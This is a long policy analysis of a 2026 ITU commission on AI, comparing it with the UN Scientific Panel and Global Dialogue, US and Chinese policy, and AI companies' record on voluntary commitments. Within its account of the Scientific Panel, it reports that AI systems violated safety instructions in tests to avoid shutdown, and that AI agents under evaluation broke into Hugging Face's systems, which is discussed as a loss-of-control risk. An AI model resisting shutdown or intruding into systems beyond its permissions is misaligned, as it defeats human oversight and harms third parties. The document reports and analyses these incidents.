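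Having no finished product after five months does not mean the Commission has failed, since ITU's advisory body on submarine cables, created in 2024, adopted its final report only in July 2026. The lack of a timetable is more concerning. ITU could publish a one-page work plan without waiting for any research, so that people would know when to expect results and whom to ask if none arrived.

### ITU's other announcements that week

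ITU made several announcements in Geneva that are more concrete than the Commission's statement. Nothing published shows that the Commission had a part in any of them, although they cover similar subjects and ITU reported them in the same press release.

On 9 July, the day after the commissioners met, ITU announced a new focus group on AI agents, called the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. It was the announcement closest to the Commission's agenda. ITU focus groups are temporary teams that study a new subject and pass their findings to the committees that write standards.

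Bogdan-Martin had explained the need for it in her keynote. Agents already buy and sell things on people's behalf, she said, but they have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers. For example, if an agent orders medicine from a wholesaler and claims to represent a pharmacy, the wholesaler needs a way to verify this. ITU has relevant experience, because its standards are used for telephone numbers and the digital certificates that computers use to identify each other.

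She also said in the keynote that ITU was already bringing experts together to write these standards, so the work was under way before the commissioners could have asked for it. They could still help, since Salesforce, Microsoft and Google all build agents and could test a draft standard on their own products.

The second announcement was that the AI Skills Coalition, ITU's training programme, had gained three new partners at its annual meeting. According to Bogdan-Martin, the coalition already had 70 partners and offered more than 200 courses in 13 languages. The commissioner will.i.am took part in the announcement. ITU is also working with him and Google, which has an executive on the Commission, to train thousands of students and teachers in AI and robotics, starting in five countries. The project is a good example of what commissioners' organisations can do together, but ITU presents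 it as part of its own skills work.

The third was that Partner2Connect had passed its $100 billion target, which ITU counted as a milestone of the WSIS Forum. Governments and companies could not have pledged that much in the six days between the Commission's launch and its first meeting, so the total reflects earlier work. At most, the Commission could help by pressing its own members to keep their pledges.

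### From July to December

On 31 July, ITU launched the AI for Good Lab to help developing economies use responsible AI on a large scale. The lab is to provide policy support, skills training and public AI infrastructure, according to a Chinese version of the announcement, PR Newswire's *国际电联推出AI for Good实验室，助力发展中经济体规模化部署负责任AI* (2026). The lab's aims are very close to the Commission's under "AI Access", but the headline and summary credit ITU with the lab and do not mention the Commission.

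The lab could make the Commission more useful by supplying the staff and technical help that a panel of busy leaders lacks. For example, Namibia's minister could offer a public service for a trial, Microsoft could contribute computing time, and the lab could run the project. The lab could also make the Commission less necessary if it lets ITU approach ministries and companies without waiting for the commissioners' yearly meeting. ITU has not explained how it will divide the work between the lab and the Commission.

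There is no sign that the commissioners met again in September, when the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week brought presidents and ministers to New York. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the Security Council about AI on 23 September, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). OpenAI has no seat on the Commission. On the same day, ITU's Fred Werner discussed the opportunities and risks of AI in an interview, GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026). Its published introduction does not mention the Commission, although Werner may have talked about it.

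The Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November, mattered more for the Commission's standing. It was the first since the launch, and gave member states a chance to endorse the Commission, ask it for reports or question how it was created. Arete News reported that the 179 participating countries agreed to expand ITU's work on AI. No resolution on the Commission has been found.

That silence may be because member states regarded the Commission as one of many activities covered by ITU's general work on AI, or because it had produced too little to discuss. Either way, a wider mandate for AI would make it easier for ITU's leadership to justify running the Commission. ITU also announced Bogdan-Martin's re-election, so the Commission keeps its vice-chair.

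On 16 November, during the conference, ITU and the Turkish presidency of COP31, that year's UN climate conference, launched the Antalya AI Pledge (ITU, 2026). The pledge is a set of commitments of the kind the Commission had promised to seek. It aims to reduce AI's environmental damage and support the use of AI against climate change. Governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups formed its initial coalition.

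Signatories commit to measurable actions in four areas:

- using cleaner energy for data centres and making them more efficient with power and water
- designing, managing or buying AI systems in line with sustainability standards, and reusing hardware
- assessing and reporting AI's environmental effects with standard methods
- providing money and technical infrastructure for climate-related AI, especially in developing countries

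Progress reviews are due at the UN climate conference every year until 2030. Arete News reported that the climate talks broke down on 22 November without a final agreement. The pledge does not depend on one, because signatories join voluntarily.

The announcement sets no common target for energy or water, so a company could choose an easy action and still count as a signatory. The pledge is still further along than anything from the Commission, since it has named areas of action, an invitation to sign and a yearly review. ITU does not mention the Commission in the announcement. It also does not list the signatories, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether Amazon, Google, Microsoft or any other commissioner's company has joined.

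## How does the Commission fit with other international work on AI?

The Commission has the weakest mandate of the three new AI bodies in the UN system. The General Assembly created the other two, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, in August 2025. The Panel assesses evidence about AI, and the Dialogue gives governments a place to debate it. The Commission could add joint projects between governments and companies, but it has not announced any.

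### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the tasks of both bodies. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and do not represent a government or employer. The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

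The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its members include Sonia Livingstone, who signed the civil society letter about the Commission, and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Benioff's company, Salesforce. Tony Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. They make up a tenth of the Panel, whereas companies and investment firms hold more than 60 per cent of the Commission's seats.

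The Panel must publish an annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can tell governments that a safeguard often fails, but not which law to pass.

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, the day before ITU announced the Commission. The central warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The experts also describe a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may find that it arrives too late. Among the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) are that:

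- over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the Global South lags far behind
- the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent
- AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down
- most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

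The Panel wrote the report in three months, and its members broadly agreed with the findings, though not on every point. They plan a fuller report for 2027.

Their first brief followed on 21 September and dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of AI if a system had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

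Because the Panel works all year, it could respond to an event within months, as the brief shows. That is an advantage over the Commission, which has no announced meeting before the 2027 summit.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to every UN member state. Accredited companies, universities and civil society groups can also attend, but individuals cannot come in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. For the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, they were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

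The meeting drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Either way, far more governments took part than have seats on the Commission.

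Before the meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, institutions and infrastructure they need. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Commission's emphasis on access therefore fits what governments asked for, but its founding texts do not mention safety.

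The Dialogue did not produce an agreement between states. Its co-chairs instead wrote a summary, in which they identified four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
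- Governments and developers must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these points, and none of the points commits a state to act. António Guterres was more specific. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), he announced a child safety pledge, a Global Fund for AI, a capacity-building network and an initiative on environmental transparency. But Guterres is stepping down as Secretary-General, so the future of all four depends partly on his successor.

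The second session, in New York in May 2027, could lead to a firmer outcome. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028. He writes that states could use it to start work on a treaty, but could also close both bodies.

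### The three bodies compared

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | The Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | The same resolution | ITU announcement, July 2026, with no known resolution |
| Members | 40 experts | No fixed membership; open to all UN member states and accredited organisations | 44 founding members, of whom 27 come from companies and investment firms |
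| Who chooses them | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments choose their own delegations | ITU has not published how it chose them |
| Output | An annual report and shorter briefs | A co-chairs' summary | Calls to action with concrete initiatives |
| To whom they answer | The General Assembly, which can end the mandate | The General Assembly, which can end the mandate | No published duty to report to anyone |

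The General Assembly has some control over the Panel, but not over its conclusions. Panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and they update the Assembly on their work up to twice a year.

### Does the Commission complement the other two?

The Commission has promised that its work "will complement" that of the Panel and the Dialogue. The civil society groups that wrote to ITU in July asked it to explain how.

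The three have separate jobs in principle, and the Hugging Face incident shows how they could fit together. The Panel concluded that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it cannot tell companies what to do. Governments could use the Dialogue to discuss whether companies should have to isolate AI agents during tests, but a two-day meeting is too short to settle the technical details. The six model developers on the Commission could agree on a shared procedure and adopt it by a fixed date. OpenAI, where the incident began, is not on the Commission, but other developers test similar agents.

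In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly encouraged UN specialised agencies, such as ITU, to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account when they help countries build AI capacity. However, the Commission's founding texts do not require it to consider the Panel's findings or respond to the Dialogue. The commissioners first met a week after the Panel published its report, and ITU's brief account of the meeting does not mention the report.

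The Commission's plans also overlap with the work of the other two. It intends to use scientific research and international data to examine how AI works in practice, which is close to the Panel's job. The Panel is better suited to this because its experts must disclose their interests and most do not work for technology companies. If the Commission needs evidence, it would do better to start from the Panel's report than to commission its own.

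The Dialogue's four themes include "bridging AI divides" and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which largely overlap with the Commission's focus areas of access and trust. A call to action that only listed priorities on these subjects would repeat the Dialogue's work with far fewer governments. Joint projects are not unique to the Commission either, since Guterres's fund and capacity-building network could seek support from the same companies. A minister in Togo who wanted help with an AI service for farmers might have to approach the fund, the network, the Commission and ITU's AI for Good Lab.

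ITU is well placed to prevent this because it helps to run all three bodies. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for the first Dialogue, two ITU officials served as rapporteurs for the Panel's report, and ITU provides the Commission's staff. But ITU also has an interest in expanding its role. Oweke writes that UN agencies' mandates on AI and digital policy often clash, and that shrinking donor funding encourages them to compete. He says some lobby governments for a stronger mandate at other agencies' expense. He wrote this before ITU launched the Commission and does not single out ITU.

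ITU has also run a parallel forum before. At its 2025 summit it held an "AI Governance Dialogue", whose co-chairs drew up "Ten Pillars for AI Governance". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggests that the pillars could feed into the UN's own Global Dialogue. That is a reasonable use of the work, but holding a separate forum left the UN system with two AI governance dialogues with nearly the same name.

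Most published criticism of duplication is about international AI work as a whole rather than the Commission. Oweke argues that the government-led AI summits, from Bletchley Park in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026, attracted attention and resources but struggled to produce coordinated, lasting results. In July, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a discussion of the summer's meetings. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks.

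ITU's claim therefore fairly describes what the Commission could do, but it will be true in practice only when the commissioners start a project that the Panel and the Dialogue could not have started.

### The absent governments

No minister from the United States, China or India is a founding member, although companies from all three countries have seats. The European Union has no official on the Commission, and Estonia is the only EU country with a government seat. The Commission therefore lacks the governments that regulate most of the leading AI developers, as well as the government of India, the most populous country. ITU has not said whether it invited these governments.

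Executives have other ways to reach some of these governments. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI to meet the leaders of the world's large, rich democracies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Commission as part of the same trend, in which company leaders join heads of state in discussions. The article, published by Brookings, also reports what unnamed participants said at the July discussion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have executives on the Commission, donate to Brookings.

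A company that wants to influence American or European policy would probably find the G7 more useful than the Commission. But the Commission offers regular contact with governments that the G7 usually leaves out, such as those of Namibia and Togo.

India is active in AI diplomacy despite its absence from the Commission. It hosted the February 2026 AI summit, which sought to put voices from the Global South at the centre. Oweke names Delhi, Brasília and Jakarta among the capitals seeking more influence over how AI is governed across borders. The Brazilian and Indonesian governments have no seat on the Commission either.

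### American policy

The United States objects to UN bodies that deal with AI governance, but it does not oppose all international cooperation on AI. The UN General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. Six months later, the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members and voted against the appointments.

The American representative called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to a UN account of the meeting. She cited national sovereignty and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

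The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

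The United States still attended the Dialogue in July, but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. The Commission's interest in spreading AI fits those aims, and it cannot regulate anyone, so Washington may object to it less than to the Panel or the Dialogue. The US government does not appear to have commented on the Commission.

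The United States prefers to work through groups it leads. One is Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU and Kazakhstan, whose AI minister also sits on the Commission. At a summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of what Tanner and colleagues call a "pro-growth approach to AI". Participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica has to offer, since it has no public plan and its funding is small for its ambitions.

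The United States also talks to China directly. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) criticised the two countries' presidents for choosing ceremony over action when they met in Washington in September. By late November, however, the governments were moving forward with a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*. The Commission has no part in either, and the two governments are unlikely to discuss their most sensitive concerns in front of the 27 companies on it.

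### China's proposals

China supports a role for the UN and presents itself as a partner for developing countries. It voted for the Panel's members in February and asked them to make capacity-building a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, called for international frameworks that would guarantee those countries a fair part in governing AI.

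China is also planning its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. They say China wants to help other countries build their own AI capabilities and close the "intelligence gap", and contrast this with exclusive clubs.

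Speakers at the discussion held by Brookings, an American think tank, said that the organisation had no Western signatories and few African ones, and that it seemed to be more about appearances than clear commitments. The organisation is too new for anyone to judge its work. An analysis on the American website Just Security linked China's support for multilateralism to its opposition to American export controls.

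The planned organisation could compete with the Commission more directly than Pax Silica does, because the organisation and the Commission both promise to help developing countries use AI. For example, Nigeria might get free Chinese models and training through Shanghai, or discounted American cloud services through the Commission. It could reasonably accept both. The Commission has the advantage of not being a Chinese or American project, although most of its AI developers are American.

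Some Chinese scholars think the rivalry can change. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a fairly hopeful account of the two presidents' meeting in May and suggests that the meeting made discussion of AI more pragmatic.

### Different rules in different countries

Even if the commissioners agree on a goal, they may struggle to apply it in every country. Axios pointed out at the launch that "responsible AI solutions" might appeal to people in Geneva but be harder to put into practice in countries whose rules are diverging.

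Differences between governments' approaches to AI grew that summer. In June, President Donald Trump signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The order rules out mandatory licences. The European Union has a binding AI Act. It postponed the act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, but transparency rules took effect on 2 August. Oweke counts more than 80 countries working on AI strategies or laws, with different priorities.

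If the Commission called for independent tests of AI systems that screen job applicants, companies in the EU would have to reconcile the tests with their existing legal duties, because the EU already classes most such systems as high-risk. In the United States, Salesforce or Microsoft could adopt the tests voluntarily, but a competitor could ignore them. A developer might also need to repeat the tests for officials in China. A goal vague enough to suit every country could avoid these problems, but it might not change what any company does.

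National governments can also prevent companies from keeping their promises. Tanner and colleagues report that the US government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to advanced American models. If Jack Clark had promised Kagame that model for hospitals in Rwanda, Anthropic might have had to break the promise.

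### What the Commission can do without the major powers

Having no state negotiators could help the Commission in some areas. UN diplomats may spend days arguing over a phrase because each government worries about the precedent it might set. The commissioners can start a project without first settling whether the UN should govern AI, and neither the United States nor China can vote it down. American companies have also joined the panel despite their government's objections to the UN's other AI bodies.

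Countries may be able to get practical help with AI without a diplomatic agreement. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that China had built other countries' capacity more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic commitments. Developers in those countries could download the models without waiting for a new international organisation.

Flood warnings would be a suitable project for the Commission. Google already uses AI to forecast river floods. Nigeria and Togo could supply local river measurements, and MTN and other mobile operators could send free warnings in local languages to people near the rivers. The partners would need permission from the participating countries, but not an agreement between the United States and China. They could measure how many people received a warning in time and how often the forecasts were wrong.

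This approach works less well when a project depends on technology that the major powers want to control. For example, the US government might object to a plan to put advanced American chips in a data centre that uses ZTE's network equipment, because American regulators treat ZTE as a security threat. The commissioners could choose another supplier, but governments absent from the Commission would still have influenced the project.

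Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific safety problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. Once a developer releases an open model, people in any country can copy it, and the developer cannot recall it. The Commission could help companies share warnings about a dangerous flaw, but it has no members from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. It would need their cooperation, and probably the Chinese government's, for the warnings to reach everyone who could act on them.

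## What can the Commission do without binding authority?

The Commission cannot require anyone to act, and a call to action does not legally bind even the commissioners who agree to it. Such a call can still change what companies and governments do if someone with power over a product, a budget or a law acts on it. Some recommendations from two earlier UN panels had this effect. AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises, and several of those companies now have executives on the Commission.

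### What ITU can make binding

ITU's strongest instruments are treaties. The Radio Regulations, which govern the use of frequencies and satellite orbits, bind member states under Article 4 of ITU's Constitution. Article 6 requires each state to make the operators it authorises comply with them. A satellite company therefore answers to the government that licensed it, not to ITU. ITU cannot fine anyone, but states mostly comply because each needs the others to keep off its frequencies.

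Treaty rules still depend on governments' consent. When ITU's members revised a separate treaty on international telecommunications in Dubai in 2012, only 89 of the 144 eligible states signed it at the conference. The United States and many European countries refused, partly because of provisions related to the Internet.

ITU's technical standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into a law or licence, or a customer puts them in a contract. Companies often follow them even when they don't have to. For example, a phone network that ignored ITU's numbering standard would struggle to receive calls from abroad.

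A call to action from the Commission is even weaker, because the Commission is not a constitutional part of ITU. Article 7 of the ITU Constitution lists those parts, from the Plenipotentiary Conference to the secretariat, and does not include it.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Convention and Radio Regulations | Member states at treaty conferences | States that have accepted them |
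| Plenipotentiary resolutions | Member states | ITU itself |
| Technical standards | ITU's members, through its standards committees | Nobody, unless a law, licence or contract requires it |
| Calls to action | The Commission | Nobody |

### What the Doha conference decided about AI

Until the Plenipotentiary Conference in November 2026, ITU's role in AI rested mainly on its *Resolution 214* (2022). In it, member states told ITU to work on AI as it relates to telecommunications and digital technologies, and to keep running the AI for Good platform with other UN agencies. The resolution does not contain the words "governance", "regulation" or "ethics". The conference could have widened or narrowed ITU's role.

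A US proposal would have explicitly barred ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a CircleID commentary by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The United States had helped propose the original resolution in 2022. Rutkowski describes the five other proposals, including one from China, India and Viet Nam, as modest.

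An outright ban would have hurt the Commission, which relies on ITU's staff for its work on trust. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that delegates agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states that attended signed the Final Acts. It also reports that ITU restricts the provisional text to authorised users, so the public record is incomplete.

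The ban proposed by the United States probably failed, since the conference reached its decisions by consensus and ITU helps run the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. But the announced priorities, like the 2022 resolution, leave out governance, regulation and ethics. ITU therefore has a strong mandate for AI standards and training, but a much weaker one for advising governments on how strictly to regulate AI companies.

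### Promises about members' own organisations

The Commission can change things most quickly if its members commit the organisations they run to action, since that needs no new law. Someone in each organisation then has to turn the promise into an instruction, with funds and a manager responsible for it. Promises often fail at this point, because they compete with work that earns money or wins votes, or because the person who made them leaves.

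Even a numerical promise can be broken without outsiders noticing. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's two leaders left the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's computing records, so they could not have noticed a shortfall earlier.

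### Standards, purchasing rules and laws

The commissioners could also send a recommendation to people who write rules. In March 2026 ITU counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development, and one of its committees was already working on identity management for AI agents. The difficulty is getting companies to help write the standards and then use them.

Stokel-Walker reported that the chair of that committee, Arnaud Taddei of the chip company Broadcom, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, whereas their Chinese counterparts had planned and organised their participation. The Commission could help because it brings the heads of large Western companies into regular contact with the agency. Their companies would then need to send engineers to the committees, which takes years of staff time and attracts little publicity.

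A voluntary standard gains much more force when a large customer requires it. In 2008 the World Wide Web Consortium, an industry standards group, published voluntary guidelines on making websites usable by people with disabilities. The US government later added them to its purchasing rules, and from January 2018 federal agencies had to meet them when they bought or built most digital products. This gave suppliers that wanted federal contracts a commercial reason to comply.

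The eight governments on the Commission could similarly agree to buy only AI agents that keep a record of their actions. Each would have to change its procurement rules and train officials to check the records. A supplier might give up a small country's contract rather than redesign its product, so the rule would work better if small countries adopted identical wording and bought together.

Trade law could also help ITU standards spread from country to country. A World Trade Organization agreement generally requires members to base product regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, which could include an ITU standard for an AI-equipped medical device. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it would probably not apply to a chatbot that people use over the Internet.

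Passing a law takes longest. A minister must persuade the cabinet, parliament must find time for the bill, and a regulator needs enough staff to enforce it. Recommendations often stall because the government changes or because companies that accepted a general principle lobby against the detailed rule.

### Pledges of money

Pledges of money are easier to check than pledges to behave responsibly, but people still dispute whether they have been met. At the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, rich countries promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that they first reached the target in 2022, two years late. Oxfam objected that much of the money was loans that poor countries would have to repay, and put the real value of the 2022 support at 35 billion dollars or less.

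The Commission would face the same arguments over an AI fund. Companies could count cloud credits at list price, though the credits cost them far less to provide, or relabel projects they had already announced. Before accepting any pledges, ITU would need to decide what counts as new money and whether to record a pledge when a company makes it or when the recipient gets the funds. Rich countries missed the deadline for the climate target despite the tracking, but the tracking prevented them from plausibly claiming they had met it.

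### Repeated statements

Statements can influence governments even if no project comes of them. In 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD's principles on AI, which are not legally binding. The G20 group of large economies drew on them for its own principles a month later, and the definition of AI in the European Union's later AI Act closely follows the OECD's. Officials drafting a law often prefer wording that other governments have already accepted.

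The OECD's text was useful to lawmakers because it defined a term they needed. A statement that AI should benefit everyone contains no wording they could copy into law. To have similar influence, the Commission could define a serious AI incident or adequate access to computing power, and use the same definition every year.

This route fails when powerful governments reject its premise. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Commission could avoid that dispute by presenting its definitions as technical help for any government that wants them.

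### What became of two earlier UN panels

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in 2018. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired it. Like the Commission, it began without a General Assembly resolution and could only make recommendations. It published its report in June 2019, less than a year after its launch.

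The High-level Advisory Body on AI followed in October 2023, with 39 members. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika of Google, who is now a commissioner. The body made seven recommendations in September 2024. The table tracks the main proposals of both panels.

| Panel | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Cooperation | A UN technology envoy | The first envoy took office in 2021, and the post grew into a UN office for digital and emerging technologies in 2025 |
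| Digital Cooperation | A platform for sharing free software and data | Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance in 2019 |
| Digital Cooperation | A stronger Internet Governance Forum, as one of three options | The Forum gained a leadership panel in 2022 but no power to make decisions |
| Digital Cooperation | Regional help desks for governments | Lapsed in that form |
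| Digital Cooperation | A global commitment on digital trust and security | Governments never adopted one as a separate text |
| AI | A scientific panel and a policy dialogue | The General Assembly created both in August 2025 |
| AI | An exchange for AI standards | Partly achieved through a shared database of over 800 standards and technical publications |
| AI | A capacity network and a global fund | Guterres announced both in July 2026 |
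| AI | A framework for AI data | Not created, although a UN group discusses data governance in general |
| AI | A UN office for AI | Not created separately; the existing technology office took on much of the work |

The advisory body had proposed a "small, agile" AI office, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. It judged it too early for Guterres's more ambitious idea, an agency to monitor AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Such inspections would have needed a treaty, or at least governments willing to let inspectors in.

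Proposals survived when a government or UN body adopted them and they did not require states to give up much control. The scientific panel and the dialogue were also well timed. Governments were already negotiating the Global Digital Compact while the advisory body was working, and they included both ideas in the text they adopted that September. American opposition came later and did not undo the result. The panel even includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

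The Commission will have a similar opening when governments review the Compact. To use it, the commissioners would need a precise proposal ready by their 2027 summit and a member state willing to put it forward. Kagame or one of the ministers could do that. But both earlier panels mainly produced UN institutions, and neither shows that a panel can get companies to change their products.

### Have AI companies kept their promises?

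The best-studied promises date from 2023 and 2024, when models were far less capable. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House meant to ensure their products were safe before release (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, Federal Times, 2023). Nine more joined over the next year. Seven of the 16 companies now have an executive on the Commission: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce.

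Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

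The study measures what companies disclose. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score zero, so the figures do not prove that 11 companies left their models unprotected. But two years after the promise, outsiders could not tell whether these companies had protected their models. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

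The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were easier to check. Signatories promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks from their models by the Paris summit in February 2025. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, 12 had published one by March 2025, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments could have prompted at most nine of the 12.

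The French non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, such as whether a company had set clear limits on acceptable risk. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could meet the deadline with a weak document because the commitment specified which subjects to cover but not how strict the limits should be.

Companies also struggled to keep their own transparency promises when they released products. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google said it was meeting.

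More recent evidence is less systematic but concerns much more capable systems. OpenAI ignored cybersecurity concerns that its staff raised months before its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI had scored highest on the White House commitments a year earlier, so a good record of disclosure evidently does not guarantee that managers will listen to a warning.

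Some governments and UN agencies no longer rely on promises alone. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. This made part of the Seoul commitment legally binding. The UN trade and development agency, UNCTAD, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News.

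### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The US government still prefers voluntary action. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Most of the debate about the commitment followed in October.

Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). They should give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors are to assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review progress reports. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes this as four layers of controls, with room for federal legislation later.

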